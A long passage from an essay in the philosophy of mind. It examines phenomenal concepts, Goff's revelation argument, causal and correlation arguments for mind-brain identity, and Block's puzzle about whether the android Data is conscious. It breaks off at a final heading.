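In 2009 Derek Ball and Michael Tye independently argued against the idea that Mary has to see red to acquire a concept of seeing red. In her paper on acquaintance, Balog lists this requirement first among the things a theory of phenomenal concepts should explain. She calls it widely accepted but notes that Tye denies it. Tye had himself defended a theory of phenomenal concepts in 2003.

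The objection draws on Tyler Burge's example of a patient who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient does not fully understand the word. He still has a belief about arthritis, which the doctor can correct, because the patient shares the word with people who understand it better. In the same way, Mary can borrow a concept of what it is like to see red from people who have seen it. While still in her room, she can believe that seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green, or wonder what seeing red is like. When she comes out and says "so *that* is what it's like", she seems to be answering the question she used to ask, which suggests that she had the concept all along. If so, she can't have acquired it when she left the room. Tye concluded that she gains acquaintance with the experience itself,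 which is not knowledge of a further truth about it.

A common reply distinguishes having a concept from *mastering* it. Cavalcanti Telles de Menezes discusses this reply as the concept-mastery objection. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis but has not mastered it. Mary may already have had the concept of seeing red while in her room, and mastered it only when she saw something red. Torin Alter made a reply of this kind to Ball in 2013, and Ball answered that the appeal to mastery fails.

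In Papineau's example of the coloured paper, Mary doesn't know whether the experience she is having is the one people call "seeing red", so she must be thinking of it in some way other than through her borrowed concept. But Ball's point applies to this new way of thinking as well. Suppose Mary names the experience "wow" and telephones a colleague who is still in a black and white room. The colleague, who has never seen a colour, can now wonder what wow is like. Papineau should accept this, since he thinks language lets people open mental files on things they have never perceived.

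Physicalists should therefore probably give up the claim that *nobody* can have the concept without having had the experience. Their explanation of Mary's case doesn't depend on it. They need only say that Mary can now think of the experience in a way she could not before, and that reasoning alone does not connect this way of thinking with what she knew in the room. But Mary and her colleague can now both think about wow, and only Mary knows what the experience is like. A physicalist who explains this difference by Mary's mastery of the concept has to say what mastery is, and Chalmers can then ask whether Zombie Mary would have it.

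## Whether having an experience reveals what it is

According to Loar and Papineau, people who think about pain by feeling it don't pick it out by any further feature. But if a person picks out her pain directly, one would expect her to notice that it is a physical state, and nobody does. Opponents of physicalism have based two arguments on this. In the older one, they ask which property of a brain state a person has in mind when she thinks of it as pain. In the other, they argue that by attending to a pain she learns what pain essentially is, and that what she learns is not physical.

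### Max Black's objection

The older argument appears in Smart's 1959 paper as an objection that he thought Max Black had first put to him. Astronomers needed observation to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus because they had picked out Venus by two properties, its appearing in the evening and its appearing in the morning. If we also need observation to learn that pain is C-fibre stimulation, then this state should have two properties too. Physiologists pick it out by what their instruments register, and the person in pain picks it out by how it feels. So the property of feeling that way may be non-physical even if the state is physical.

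1. Pain is C-fibre stimulation, but nobody can know this a priori.
2. When an identity is true but not a priori, its two terms pick out their referent by different properties.
3. So "pain" picks out C-fibre stimulation by a property that physiologists do not use to pick it out.
4. This property is not physical, because a person in pain can't tell a priori that any physical description applies to what she feels.
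5. So some property of C-fibre stimulation is not physical.

A physicalist can reply that the property behind "pain" is a property of the brain. But nobody could know that a priori either, so by the second step this identity needs two further properties, and the question comes up again.

Smart tried to avoid the problem by analysing reports of experience in *topic-neutral* terms, which leave open whether the thing reported is physical. On his analysis, someone who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she sees an orange in good light. Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, points out that this makes it an a priori matter what an experience is, which an a posteriori physicalist cannot accept. He makes the same objection to Perry's suggestion that Mary picks out her new experience as the sensation she is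 attending to. If we understand "sensation" and "attending" in topic-neutral terms, a zombie could have that concept too.

So the argument can lead a physicalist to a priori physicalism rather than dualism. Its main modern defender, Stephen White, has used it for both purposes. According to Block, White first used it to support a functional analysis of experience and later to argue for dualism.

### White's defence of the second step

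White published his version in 1986 and developed it in a chapter of Koons and Bealer's collection *The Waning of Materialism* (2010). He supports the second step by considering what makes a mistaken person rational. Suppose Smith gives money for "research into the nature of water", because he thinks all life depends on water, but gives nothing for "research into the nature of H2O", which he takes to be a rare and inert substance. Smith is wrong but not irrational. We can show this by describing a possible world that matches his beliefs, where a clear liquid fills the lakes and the words "water" and "H2O" stand for two different substances. As in Kripke's examples, water is still H2O in that world, but the properties Smith associates with the two words belong to different things there.

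Suppose someone believes that she is in pain and that her C-fibres are not firing. She may be as rational as Smith. White thinks we again need a possible world that matches what she believes about ours, and therefore a property of her pain that could occur without the physiological one. Pointing out that her words for pain and C-fibre firing have different causes or play different roles in her brain wouldn't show that her belief is reasonable from her own point of view, because she need not know about those differences.

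White also requires the properties to be *thin*, meaning that anyone who understands the word for such a property can work out everything about what the property is in itself. Being a telephone and being a hill are thin, but being water isn't, because chemists had something to discover about it. White argues that if the hurtfulness of pain had a hidden physical nature, the sufferer would pick it out by only one aspect, and we would then have to ask whether that aspect was physical. He does not say at which level a non-physical property appears, only that there must be one at some level because otherwise the questions would never end.

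### Loar's and Block's replies

Loar replies to the second step that the two concepts may differ only in how people use them. He thinks his opponents assume without argument that observation can be needed to know an identity only if at least one of its terms picks out its referent by a contingent property.

Block gives a non-mental counterexample to this assumption. Suppose that before George W. Bush was conceived, a doctor had named the sperm "Herbert" and the egg "Barbara". It would take observation to know that the person who came from Herbert is the person who came from Barbara. Yet on Kripke's view of origins, Bush could not have come from any other sperm or egg, so neither description uses a contingent property of his. White accepts the example and weakens the assumption. He no longer requires the two properties to be contingent, only that they could belong to different things. The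 example meets this requirement because Herbert could have fertilised another egg. This revision seems fair. Block's example still involves two properties, so it does not show that one could be enough.

In his main reply, Block accepts that a person picks out her pain by a property, but he says that this property is pain itself. He holds that she thinks about her pain by using a sample of it, so there is no further property to explain. If pain is physical, so is the property by which she picks it out.

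Block answers the fourth step with the phrase "that very wet thing". Someone might use it to pick out a soaked towel by its wetness. Being wet is a physical property, since it is being covered or soaked with H2O, but the speaker may never have heard of hydrogen. So people can pick something out by a physical property without being able to describe that property in physical terms. Block thinks this is easy to miss because we confuse the property with the person's way of thinking about it. A person's way of thinking about pain contains no physical vocabulary, but physicalism is not the view that every thought is in the vocabulary of physics.

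White would answer that wetness is not thin, because people recognise it by how it looks and feels, whereas pain has no further look or feel. Block replies that insisting on thin properties assumes what White has to prove, since the only candidates would be functional properties and non-physical ones. He makes the same objection to the demand for a possible world to match every rational mistake. If that demand is legitimate, dualism follows immediately from the arguments of Kripke and Chalmers, and Black's objection adds nothing to them. Block is probably right about this, since White himself compares his worlds to Chalmers's primary intensions.

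Block's reply has an awkward consequence. If "C-fibre stimulation" also picked out the state by way of the state itself, it and "pain" would pick it out by the same property, and it would be hard to see why anyone needed observation to connect them. Block therefore says that scientific terms pick out a brain state only by some aspect of it, such as the radiation by which instruments detect it. Richard Boyd had made a related suggestion against Kripke in 1980, that what we really imagine is pain without the *signs* of C-fibre stimulation. White objects that we can be clear that we mean the stimulation itself, not whatever passes the usual tests for it, and still imagine pain without it just as easily. Block makes a similar point against Perry, that a person could identify a brain state by its essential properties and still wonder whether it could occur without this feeling.

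Block can say that these essential properties are still only aspects of the state. But Loar thought that neuroscience could describe what the state consists in. A physicalist who agrees with him has to explain how someone could know from neuroscience what a state is, be directly aware of it when she feels it, and still not realise that it is the same state.

### Revelation, and transparent and opaque concepts

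*Revelation* is the thesis that, in Liu's words, "the essences of phenomenal properties are revealed in experience". Goff's version, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, is that a psychologically normal person can come to know the real nature of a quality of her experience by attending to it. A bird presumably feels pain but can't attend to its pain in this way, so it learns nothing about what pain is. On a partial version of the thesis, which Goff calls *semi-revelation*, attending to an experience reveals only some aspect of its nature.

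Goff follows Kit Fine, who understands a thing's essence as what makes it the kind of thing it is. The "real nature" of pain, in this sense, does not include everything that is true of pain. For example, you can't find out how many other people have a headache by attending to yours. Some necessary truths are also excluded. Pain is necessarily such that 100 × 127 = 12,700, but you can't learn that by having a headache. Similarly, Socrates is necessarily either Socrates or the Eiffel Tower, but that isn't what makes him what he is.

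The essence of a property is what it is for something to have that property. Goff imagines a game of guessing David's favourite property. He can refer to it from the start as "David's favourite property", and can even use those words rigidly, but he does not know what the property is until David tells him it is sphericity. To be spherical is to have every point on the surface equally far from the centre, and anyone who has the concept of sphericity can know this a priori.

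Like Howell, Goff calls such a concept *transparent* and the ordinary concept of water *opaque*, but he distinguishes four cases. The last three examples below come from Lewtas's *What New Wave Materialists Can't Say* (2014).

| Concept | What it tells a person about the thing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Its whole essence | "Sphere" |
| Translucent | Part of its essence | "Heart", which tells her that the organ pumps blood but not what it is made of |
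| Mildly opaque | Only features it might have lacked | "Water", which tells her that the stuff is clear and drinkable |
| Radically opaque | Nothing | "That stuff", taken apart from whatever the speaker is pointing at |

### The argument from revelation

Goff's argument against physicalism is short:

1. By attending to an experience, we can come to know its real nature.
2. If that nature were physical or functional, we could learn by introspection that it was.
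3. We can't learn this by introspection.
4. So the nature of the experience is neither physical nor functional.

An a priori physicalist may reject the third premise and say that anyone who reflects on the concept of pain can see that pain is a causal role, but a posteriori physicalists have to accept the premise. They can deny that attending to an experience reveals what it is, but Goff (2011), in *A posteriori physicalists get our phenomenal concepts wrong*, argues that this gives up what made their view attractive. They objected that Lewis and Armstrong leave us no way of thinking about pain except by its causal role. But if the concept of pain is opaque, we learn "nothing of what it is for something to feel pain" by thinking about how pain feels. Goff finds this equally far from common sense.

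Martine Nida-Rümelin argues for a similar conclusion. Her *Grasping phenomenal properties* (2006) distinguishes having a concept of a property from *grasping* the property, which requires understanding what it is to have it. Nida-Rümelin (2002) sketches the argument with three premises: for any physical property, some physical concept could in principle capture its nature; only phenomenal concepts can capture the nature of phenomenal properties; and phenomenal concepts are not physical concepts.

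A physicalist will object to the word "only", because the nature of an experience might be accessible to us in both ways. In another version, Nida-Rümelin meets this objection with the premise that if two concepts reveal the nature of the same property, they can't be cognitively independent. Someone who had both concepts could tell that they were concepts of the same property.

Goff's argument depends on what people learn by attending to their experiences. Unlike Chalmers's, it does not need a general principle that whatever is conceivable is possible, or any claim about concepts such as "water". As Goff intends, it also does not count against Russellian monism, because if the inner nature of C-fibre stimulation is itself an experience, a person may learn that nature by having the experience.

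### Denying that attention reveals the essence

Loar's writings contain a reply to the first premise. Saying that a concept "captures the essence" of pain may mean only that it refers to pain directly and rigidly, or it may mean that the concept reveals what pain consists in. Loar accepts the first claim but not the second, and direct reference does not imply revelation. Goff quotes Papineau as going further, holding that our most basic concepts connect with reality through "facts external to our a priori grasp". Balog sounds closer to Goff when she writes of a substantial insight into the nature of experience, but she adds that this insight reveals nothing about experience's metaphysical nature.

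A physicalist who takes this line should not say that the concept of pain is *mildly* opaque, because that would make the feeling a contingent sign of pain, so that someone could feel pain without being in pain. In *A Posteriori Physicalism and Introspection*, Elpidorou warns that physicalists who revise the ordinary concept of pain this much lose their reason for preferring a posteriori to a priori physicalism. He also finds it odd to say that the concept is *radically* opaque, though he isn't sure this is enough to refute the view.

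Elpidorou therefore recommends that physicalists treat the concept as translucent and say that introspection reveals part of what pain is. Goff had argued that physicalists can't say this. He reasoned that every aspect of a wholly physical state is physical, so a person who learned part of the state's nature would learn that it had a physical aspect, and she doesn't learn that through introspection.

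Elpidorou first replies with the example of the concept of a jellyfish. Someone who has this concept knows that jellyfish have tentacles and soft bodies. These are physical features, but she need not think of them *as* physical. He admits that Goff could call the concept mildly opaque, since an automaton might also have tentacles and a soft body.

Elpidorou relies more on an ambiguity in "physical". In the narrow sense, the word covers only what physicists posit, such as quarks and charge. In the broad sense, it covers whatever these necessitate, including stones and tables. We can see that a table is solid without seeing its particles, and the feeling of pain may be physical in the same broad sense. He thinks Goff can't simply deny this, because an argument against physicalism must not assume that physicalism is false.

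This shows that a physicalist can consistently accept partial revelation. But the comparison with the table is imperfect, because people can deduce that the table is solid from facts about its particles, while a posteriori physicalists deny that anyone could deduce how pain feels from physical facts. If how pain feels is part of its essence, then a full physical account either omits that part or includes it in a form that nobody could recognise, and Elpidorou has to accept the second option.

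### Knowing one nature in two ways

*Dual revelation* is Goff's name for the idea that we can know the nature of a single property in two conceptually unrelated ways. A physicalist who accepts it can say that we can learn what pain is both from a complete neuroscience and from introspection, and can reject the second premise of Goff's argument. Goff mentions Nic Damnjanovic as a defender of this view and notes that Esa Diaz-Leon and Henry Taylor have tried to make sense of it. Lewtas finds it in Hill, McLaughlin and some passages of Loar. Lewtas objects that two complete and accurate representations of the same thing could not differ in this way, so either one misrepresents it or they represent different things.

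There seems to be no other property whose nature we clearly know in two separate ways. Nobody can give a second definition of a sphere whose connection to the usual one can't be deduced. As a possible example, Taylor suggests John Heil and C. B. Martin's view that what a thing is like in itself and what it is disposed to do are the same property. But many philosophers doubt that view too, so it is not much help as an uncontroversial example.

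Goff also argues that dual revelation would make it too easy to justify believing in things. Suppose an old man comes out of a forest and says a kindly spirit lives there. Normally we would want better evidence than his word before accepting that the spirit exists. But if dual revelation is allowed, a believer can identify the spirit with the bark of the trees and claim to have added nothing to what we already believe exists.

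The physicalist has a fairly good answer to this. The main problem with the spirit is that there is hardly any reason to think it exists, and identifying it with bark does not give us one. But nobody needs persuading that pains exist, and pains vary with what happens in the brain.

Goff's complaint that dual revelation makes the world unintelligible is harder to answer. An all-powerful being who fully understood both pain and C-fibre stimulation would be surprised that she couldn't create one without the other. A physicalist could reply to Kripke's story about God that we imagine a further choice only because our knowledge is limited. Dual revelation rules out that explanation here, because this being knows the essence of both pain and C-fibre stimulation.

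### Whether phenomenal concepts mislead us

James Tartaglia, a physicalist, agrees with the dualists about the content of phenomenal concepts, but argues in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness* that these concepts misrepresent experiences. He thinks we should drop the phenomenal part of our concept of consciousness, as people once dropped the idea that whales are fish, and return to the physicalism of the 1950s. A major drawback is that, on his view, nothing has the qualities that people seem to find in their experiences.

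Darragh Byrne (2016), in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent?*, defends phenomenal concepts against Tartaglia. If such a concept refers directly and has little or no content beyond its referent, it is hard to see how it could misdescribe that referent, let alone describe it as non-physical. Byrne thinks that phenomenal concepts don't present experiences as either physical or non-physical. His example is Alice, who has both a phenomenal and a scientific concept of pain but doesn't know that they are concepts of the same thing. Despite her ignorance, neither concept misrepresents pain. If she goes on to believe that there are two properties, her belief is mistaken, though it may well fit her evidence.

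Tartaglia objects that if pain is a way of appearing to someone, a scientific account of the brain state should include this, and it doesn't. Byrne replies that a scientific account need not cover everything essential to a thing. Perhaps a particular animal could not have had different parents, but a zoologist can explain what sort of animal it is without naming them. He concedes that a complete account of pain would have to say how it appears. In his view, physicalism is the claim that everything is physical, not that physics can explain everything. Physicalists who define their view by what physics can explain cannot accept this reply.

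### How well we know our own experiences

Goff does not rest revelation on intuition alone. He thinks that it explains two facts about self-knowledge, and that physicalists can't explain both.

The first is certainty. If Goff has just lost a leg and attends to the agony, he can be certain that he feels like *that*. He can't be equally certain that there is a laptop in front of him, since there is a very small chance that a computer is feeding him hallucinations. Goff claims only that people can put themselves in a position where they have no reason to doubt what they are experiencing, not that they are never wrong about it.

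The second is *phenomenal insight*. We know that experiencing red is more like experiencing orange than experiencing green. Goff counts this as a priori because we can't conceive of it being false, even though we need the experiences to form the concepts.

A physicalist can explain certainty by saying that the thought "I feel like this" contains the feeling, so it can't be false. Goff doubts this is enough, and he seems right. Someone who believes a theorem because a coin came up heads also has a belief that couldn't have been false, but she has no right to be certain of it. Goff grants the point for the sake of argument, because he thinks the account fails to explain insight anyway. If we learn nothing about the nature of the experience from the concept, it should be conceivable that red is more like green.

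Other physicalists build descriptions into our concepts of experiences. Robert Schroer suggests that we think of an orange experience as made up of a red and a yellow element, with a certain saturation and lightness. We can then know a priori that it resembles an experience of red, because both contain a red element. But a mechanism in the brain has to detect which description fits the present experience, and that mechanism can go wrong, as eyesight can. Schroer's account therefore explains how we have insight into our experiences, but not how we could be certain about them.

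Goff questions whether partial revelation can explain both why a person is certain of her agony and why she learns only an aspect of it. If she is in touch with only an aspect, it is unclear why she is certain of the whole. If she is in touch with the whole, it is unclear why she learns only an aspect.

Goff may dismiss the account based on samples too quickly. A sample gives a person more information than a bare name does. If her thought about red and orange contains both experiences, she can compare them and may be able to tell that they are alike without knowing what either consists in. Since she would have the same samples whenever she thought about the two in this way, she could never think of them as unlike. This would explain why we get such comparisons right. It is less able to explain why we seem to *understand* the resemblance and not just always find it. So physicalists who deny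 revelation can explain much of the reliability of self-knowledge, but they have more trouble explaining the impression that nothing about our own pain is hidden from us.

Physicalists may be able to make use of the intuition that having an experience reveals what it is. Liu argues that this idea, known as revelation, is intuitive and plausibly underlies the persistent intuition of dualism. If people tacitly assume that attending to pain shows them everything that pain is, and they find nothing physical there, they will naturally conclude that it isn't physical. This could explain why even convinced physicalists like Papineau still have the impression that pain is something extra. But it would be a reason to distrust that impression only if revelation is false, and then physicalists also have to explain why nearly everyone finds revelation so easy to believe.

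## The evidence for an identity, and which physical property it favours

Even if one of these replies works, it shows only that pain could be a physical state despite seeming not to be. We still need evidence to believe that pain is physical and to say which physical state it is. Physicalists rely mostly on two arguments, one about what experiences cause and the other about how closely experiences vary with events in the brain.

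### The causal argument

Someone with a headache reaches for an aspirin, and it seems obvious that the pain makes her do it. But a physiologist who traced the movement back through her muscles, nerves and brain cells would expect to find only electrical and chemical causes. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, regards this as a compelling reason to be a physicalist. Set out in full, the argument runs:

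1. Experiences have physical effects, such as the movement of an arm.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So experiences are physical.

Philosophers call the second premise the *causal closure of the physical*. Papineau notes that the premise, stated more carefully, is that earlier physical events and the laws of physics determine later physical events, or at least their chances.

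Dualists disagree about which premise to give up. Interactionists such as Descartes think a non-physical mind moves the body, so they have to reject the second. Epiphenomenalists reject the first, because they think the brain produces experiences that have no physical effects. Leibniz also has to reject it, since he held that God set mind and body running in step without either affecting the other. A dualist could instead reject the third premise and say that the pain and a brain event are each enough to move the arm, as two bullets might each be enough to kill a man. Russellian monists try to keep all three by making experience part of the inner nature of the physical cause. Papineau doubts that this gives experience any real influence. On the monists' view, an inner nature without experience could have moved the arm in the same way.

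There is little reason to reject the third premise. If the brain event would have moved the arm anyway, it is hard to say what evidence could show that the pain contributed anything. Rejecting the first premise is stranger, because it implies that an epiphenomenalist's own experiences play no part in making her believe in experiences. Papineau thinks this arguably makes epiphenomenalism self-defeating.

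The second premise rests on observation, and scientists have not always accepted it. Papineau points out that from Newton's time into the twentieth century they allowed that matter could be moved not only by impact and gravity but also by chemical, magnetic, vital and mental forces. Most gave up mental forces only in the middle of the twentieth century, when they came to understand the electrochemistry of neurons in detail. All the familiar modern arguments for physicalism date from about then, and Papineau says they all rely on some version of causal closure. An interactionist can fairly say that nobody has traced every cause of a movement through a living brain. But she should then expect some neurons to fire when their chemistry and electrical inputs would have left them silent, and nobody has found any.

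The conclusion is that the headache that moved this arm was physical. This falls short of a type identity, because another kind of physical event might be responsible for headaches in other creatures. The conclusion may also favour neural states over functional ones. If being in pain is being in some state or other that plays the pain role, then the state that plays the role seems to cause the behaviour, and the functional state does not. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) asks whether a disposition to say "ouch" can cause someone to say "ouch", and leaves the question open.

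### From correlation to identity

Hill and McLaughlin argue for type identities from the correlation between experiences and brain states. McLaughlin starts from his Correlation Thesis. Closer To Truth's *McLaughlin's Neurobiologicalism* explains this as the claim that for every type of sensation there is a type of physical or functional state such that, by a law of nature, a creature has the sensation if and only if it is in that state. Dualists can accept this too, so his argument concerns what best explains it. If pain is a neural state, the two always occur together because they are the same thing. Anyone who rejects the identity has to accept the correlation as a brute fact or add basic laws of the sort that Smart wanted to avoid.

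Hohwy (2011), in *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*, argues that if chemists have good evidence that water and H2O always occur together, the best explanation is that they are identical. Neither comes first, which counts against one causing the other. A common cause would not explain why interfering with one of them, say by disturbing its hydrogen bonds, also changes the other. A special law tying water to H2O would fit badly with the rest of science, and it was very unlikely to begin with that God arranged the match. The identity also helps chemists explain why water expands when it freezes. Hohwy thinks the same reasoning supports the identity of experiences with brain states.

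Much of this evidence does not favour the identity theory over dualism, though. A dualist who believes that strict laws link brain states to pains also predicts that the pain will change whenever a surgeon changes the brain state. Polger recounts that Smart saw this and disagreed with Place, who thought the identity theory was an empirical hypothesis. Smart agreed if the rival hypothesis was that sensations are kidney processes. But he thought no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, so we have to choose the simpler theory. He compared this to choosing between evolution and a creationist story that fits the same fossils, where the fossils alone cannot decide.

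The argument from correlation depends heavily on simplicity, and it should persuade only people who think that nothing rules the identity out. Hohwy admits that he sets aside the arguments of Descartes, Kripke and Chalmers when he first draws his conclusion. Russellian monists object that they can explain the correlation equally well, and can also explain why experience seems so unlike anything physical.

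Papineau argues that the widespread feeling that pain is something over and above the brain is not evidence against the identity. An observation is evidence against a theory only if it is less likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Epiphenomenalists and Russellian monists agree with physicalists about how the brain works, and so about what leads people to *say* that pain seems non-physical. People would say it whichever of these views was true. This is a good point about what people say, but a dualist may answer that her evidence is the pain itself.

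### Kim's objection

Jaegwon Kim denies that an identity can explain a correlation. As Smart said, nothing is correlated with itself, so if pain is a brain state, there is no correlation to explain. Hohwy replies that we want to explain our *evidence* of a correlation, the scans and reports that regularly occur together, and we can have that evidence before we know whether there are two things or one. This seems right. Detectives who notice that the lodger is always out when the burglar is at work can explain this evidence by concluding that the lodger is the burglar.

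Kim's other objection is more difficult. He argues that we cannot infer an identity on the ground that it is part of the best explanation, because an identity is only a rule for rewriting and does not explain anything. For example, ice floats because the oxygen atom in each H2O molecule attracts hydrogen atoms in neighbouring molecules. When the molecules slow down enough, these attractions hold them in an open lattice, which is less dense than the liquid. Kim thinks that these facts about molecules are the whole explanation. When we add that the lattice is ice and that slowing the molecules down is cooling the water, we only rewrite the result in everyday words.

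*Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (Morris 2011) sets out Block's reply to Kim, which is that explanation depends on how we describe a fact. Someone can know that a lattice has formed without knowing that the water has frozen, and can likewise have an explanation of why the lattice formed without having one of why the water froze. If we had only correlations, we could explain why something correlated with cooling produces something correlated with ice, but not why cooling produces ice. Block concedes that Kim is right if explanations relate facts however we describe them. Morris adds that Block's reply shows how identities could explain something, but not that they explain it better than the alternatives.

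In a different reply, Hohwy says that the identity competes with a common cause, a special law and divine arrangement. Leaving it out makes the explanation worse, he says, because we also lose the evidence against these rivals. Kim could answer that this evidence supports the identity by eliminating its competitors, whether or not the identity explains anything. But Hill and McLaughlin could grant this, because if every other account of the evidence is worse, we have a reason to accept the identity, whatever we call the reasoning.

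The case of pain still differs from that of water. Papineau suggests that if pain is the firing of certain neurons, we can understand why a trapped nerve causes it and why aspirin relieves it. A dualist can explain this too, by saying that the nerve makes the neurons fire and that a law links the firing to the pain. She needs one more law than the physicalist does, so the physicalist's advantage is again simplicity.

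### How confidence in an identity can rise and fall

Hohwy also describes how a well-supported identity can come to look doubtful. He imagines physicists who find that two kinds of particle, snarks and boojums, always occur together, and who conclude that snarks are boojums. But the only sign of a boojum is a vapour trail, and someone asks whether there could be trails without boojums. The physicists can't use the trails themselves to rule this out, so they should be less confident than before, even though they have discovered nothing new and snarks may still be boojums. Hohwy calls boojums *evidentially insulated* because there are so few ways of getting evidence about them. A second way of detecting them would restore the physicists' confidence.

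Hohwy then adapts the story of Mary. Baker studies the brain from inside a room and has never felt pain or seen colours. He has other people's reports of their experiences, finds that these go with certain brain states, and reasonably concludes that the experiences are the brain states. Then he starts to worry that the people making the reports feel nothing, or that the reports are scrambled, so that people who report seeing red are having all sorts of experiences. A textbook saying that the reports are reliable is no help, because it is based on reports too. Once Baker leaves the room, he can compare his own experiences with what he is inclined to say about them, reason that other people are probably like him, and recover his confidence. Hohwy compares this to checking with an electron microscope what one has already seen through an optical one, a check that need not reveal a new property.

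Hohwy offers this as a new explanation of why the identity seems contingent, namely that we imagine experience to be more insulated than it is. The explanation fits Baker better than it fits most people who find pain and the brain separable. They have been in pain and do not suspect that their own reports are empty. They can grant that the correlation is perfect and still wonder whether there is one thing or two.

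The story shows that the evidence is weakest for creatures whose physical make-up is very different from Baker's. His reasoning about other people depends on their being built as he is. For a very different creature, he has no reports he can trust and can't introspect on its behalf, and Hohwy says we have no idea what a further method would be like.

### What C-fibres do

Taken literally, the textbook identity of pain with C-fibre stimulation is false. Block calls the example "neurologically ridiculous".

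C-fibres are outside the brain. They are thin nerve fibres that run through the body to the spinal cord. They lack the fatty sheath that speeds signals along other nerves, and their signals travel at less than two metres a second. *Modelling the memory of unmyelinated axons* (2026) describes how researchers record from single C-fibres by inserting an electrode with a tip five thousandths of a millimetre wide into a nerve at a volunteer's ankle.

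Many C-fibres are not involved in pain. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* reports recordings from 38 working C-fibres in three people with congenital insensitivity to pain. Ten had the profile of temperature sensors, five of light-touch sensors, and 23 of fibres that carry signals outwards from the sympathetic nervous system. None had the profile of a *nociceptor*, a fibre that responds to harmful or potentially harmful stimuli, although researchers regularly find nociceptors among the C-fibres of healthy people.

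Nociceptors can fire without any pain. Most people find a pinprick sharp but not painful, yet according to *Central sensitization and pain hypersensitivity*, recordings show that pinpricks activate nociceptors in the skin. *Analysis of Nociceptive Information Encoded in the Temporal Discharge Patterns* reports that activating C-fibres does not always lead to the behaviour expected of an animal in pain. *Early Detection of Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* does cite a finding that 87 per cent of participants with painful diabetic nerve damage had nociceptive C-fibres that fired spontaneously. This is evidence that C-fibres help to cause pain, but not that pain is identical to their firing.

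None of this affects the philosophical arguments, which used "C-fibre stimulation" as a placeholder. Papineau prefers the example of certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and Block uses oscillations between the cortex and the thalamus, which Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed as the basis of visual experience. These are at least states of the brain, but they are still only examples. Using a placeholder can make it easy to forget how much is unknown. Hill and McLaughlin argue from a lawful correlation between each type of experience and some type of physical state, but nobody yet knows which state that is for pain.

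*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* cites studies in which brain activity was measurably different, for example weaker, when people were not conscious of something than when they were. It concludes that the same neural state does not occur sometimes with pain and sometimes without. This evidence is encouraging for identity theorists, but the conclusion, even if correct, would not answer Kripke, who asked whether the state *could* have occurred without pain.

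### Multiple realisation

Neuroscientists might find the state that goes with pain in human beings, but Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Block argued that if mental states are functional states, they are not physical ones, because different physical states can play the same role. A brain and an electronic calculator can both add two, so adding two cannot be an electronic state. A state that plays a role *realises* the corresponding functional property. For example, a pill is a sleeping pill if it has some property that causes sleep. Being a barbiturate is one such property, but other properties could also cause sleep. If pain is like this, it is *multiply realisable*, as Lewis supposed when he imagined a Martian that feels pain but has no neurons.

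An a posteriori physicalist could identify pain with a neural property or with the functional property which that neural property realises. In humans the two always occur together, so evidence from humans will not show which of them is pain. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, repeats a warning from Michel that using other animals as a test is circular. To find out whether pain is multiply realisable, meaning that it can have different physical bases, we need to know whether an animal with a very different nervous system is in pain, but to know that, we first need to know whether pain is multiply realisable.

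Kim suggested that there may be no single science of thought. There could be a science of human thought and another of Martian thought, with one word covering both, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. Block thinks this might be acceptable for thought but not for experience. If a Martian's pain feels like mine, we really do have something in common, and a physicalist should expect that similarity to have a scientific basis.

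### Block's harder problem

Block develops this into a puzzle about Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In Block's version, Data's states are related to one another, to what happens to him and to what he does in every way that common sense recognises in us. If you injure him, he moans in the right circumstances. But the mechanisms behind this are quite different from ours. They share no physical properties with our brain mechanisms except ones that toasters have too. Block argues as follows:

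1. We have no reason to believe that such a machine is impossible.
2. Data's functioning as we do is a reason to think he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel that reason.
3. The fact that his mechanisms are so different does not justify believing that he is not conscious.
4. We have no conception of what would justify believing either that he is conscious or that he is not.

To illustrate the second step, Block imagines finding that the state which plays the pain role in an android only regulates the pituitary gland in humans. We would then have much less reason to think the android feels pain. Block stipulates that Data has no parts that would provide such evidence.

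Neuroscience may never settle the matter, because the science of consciousness has to start from creatures we already take to be conscious, namely ourselves and animals with similar brains. Even if it found that all our experiences involve a certain kind of oscillation, we would not know whether a creature without the oscillation has no experiences or has experiences with another basis.

A physicalist who thinks that Data is conscious has to say what he and we share. She might say that consciousness is the property of having either our mechanism or Data's. Block replies that we don't accept identities of this sort elsewhere. When molten glass hardens without forming a lattice, we say that this is a different process from freezing, rather than defining freezing as either lattice formation or this other kind of hardening. She might instead identify consciousness with the functional organisation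 that Data shares with us. But suppose psychologists found that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. This effect isn't part of common sense, so it isn't part of the role that Data shares. The identity might then explain why people in pain say "ouch", but not why sounds seem higher to them, and there seems no good reason to explain the two effects differently.

Block claims only that we could not have good reason to believe either proposal, not that either is false. We could have reason to believe only one physicalist hypothesis, that all conscious beings, and nothing else, share some deep physical property, which Data would lack. But we cannot rule out the other two proposals, so we cannot conclude that Data is not conscious.

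McLaughlin thinks that we can. We are confident that human babies feel things, although they function very differently from adults, because they are made as we are. We think the same about a paralysed person with advanced dementia. A robot that behaved exactly like a baby would give us little reason to think it felt anything. According to McLaughlin, similar behaviour matters only because it usually indicates similar physical make-up, and in Data's case we know that it doesn't. Block replies that Data shares physical properties with us, if we count the either-or property and the shared organisation, and that McLaughlin has given no reason to exclude these. McLaughlin's cases show how heavily we rely on physical similarity. But if finding out what Data is made of removes our reason for thinking he is conscious, it doesn't thereby give us a reason to think he isn't.

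Because of this problem, inference to the best explanation may be unable to select a single property. The problem does not refute the identity theory, since pain may be a neural state even if we can never find out whether Data feels pain.

### Whether there is a fact about which property it is

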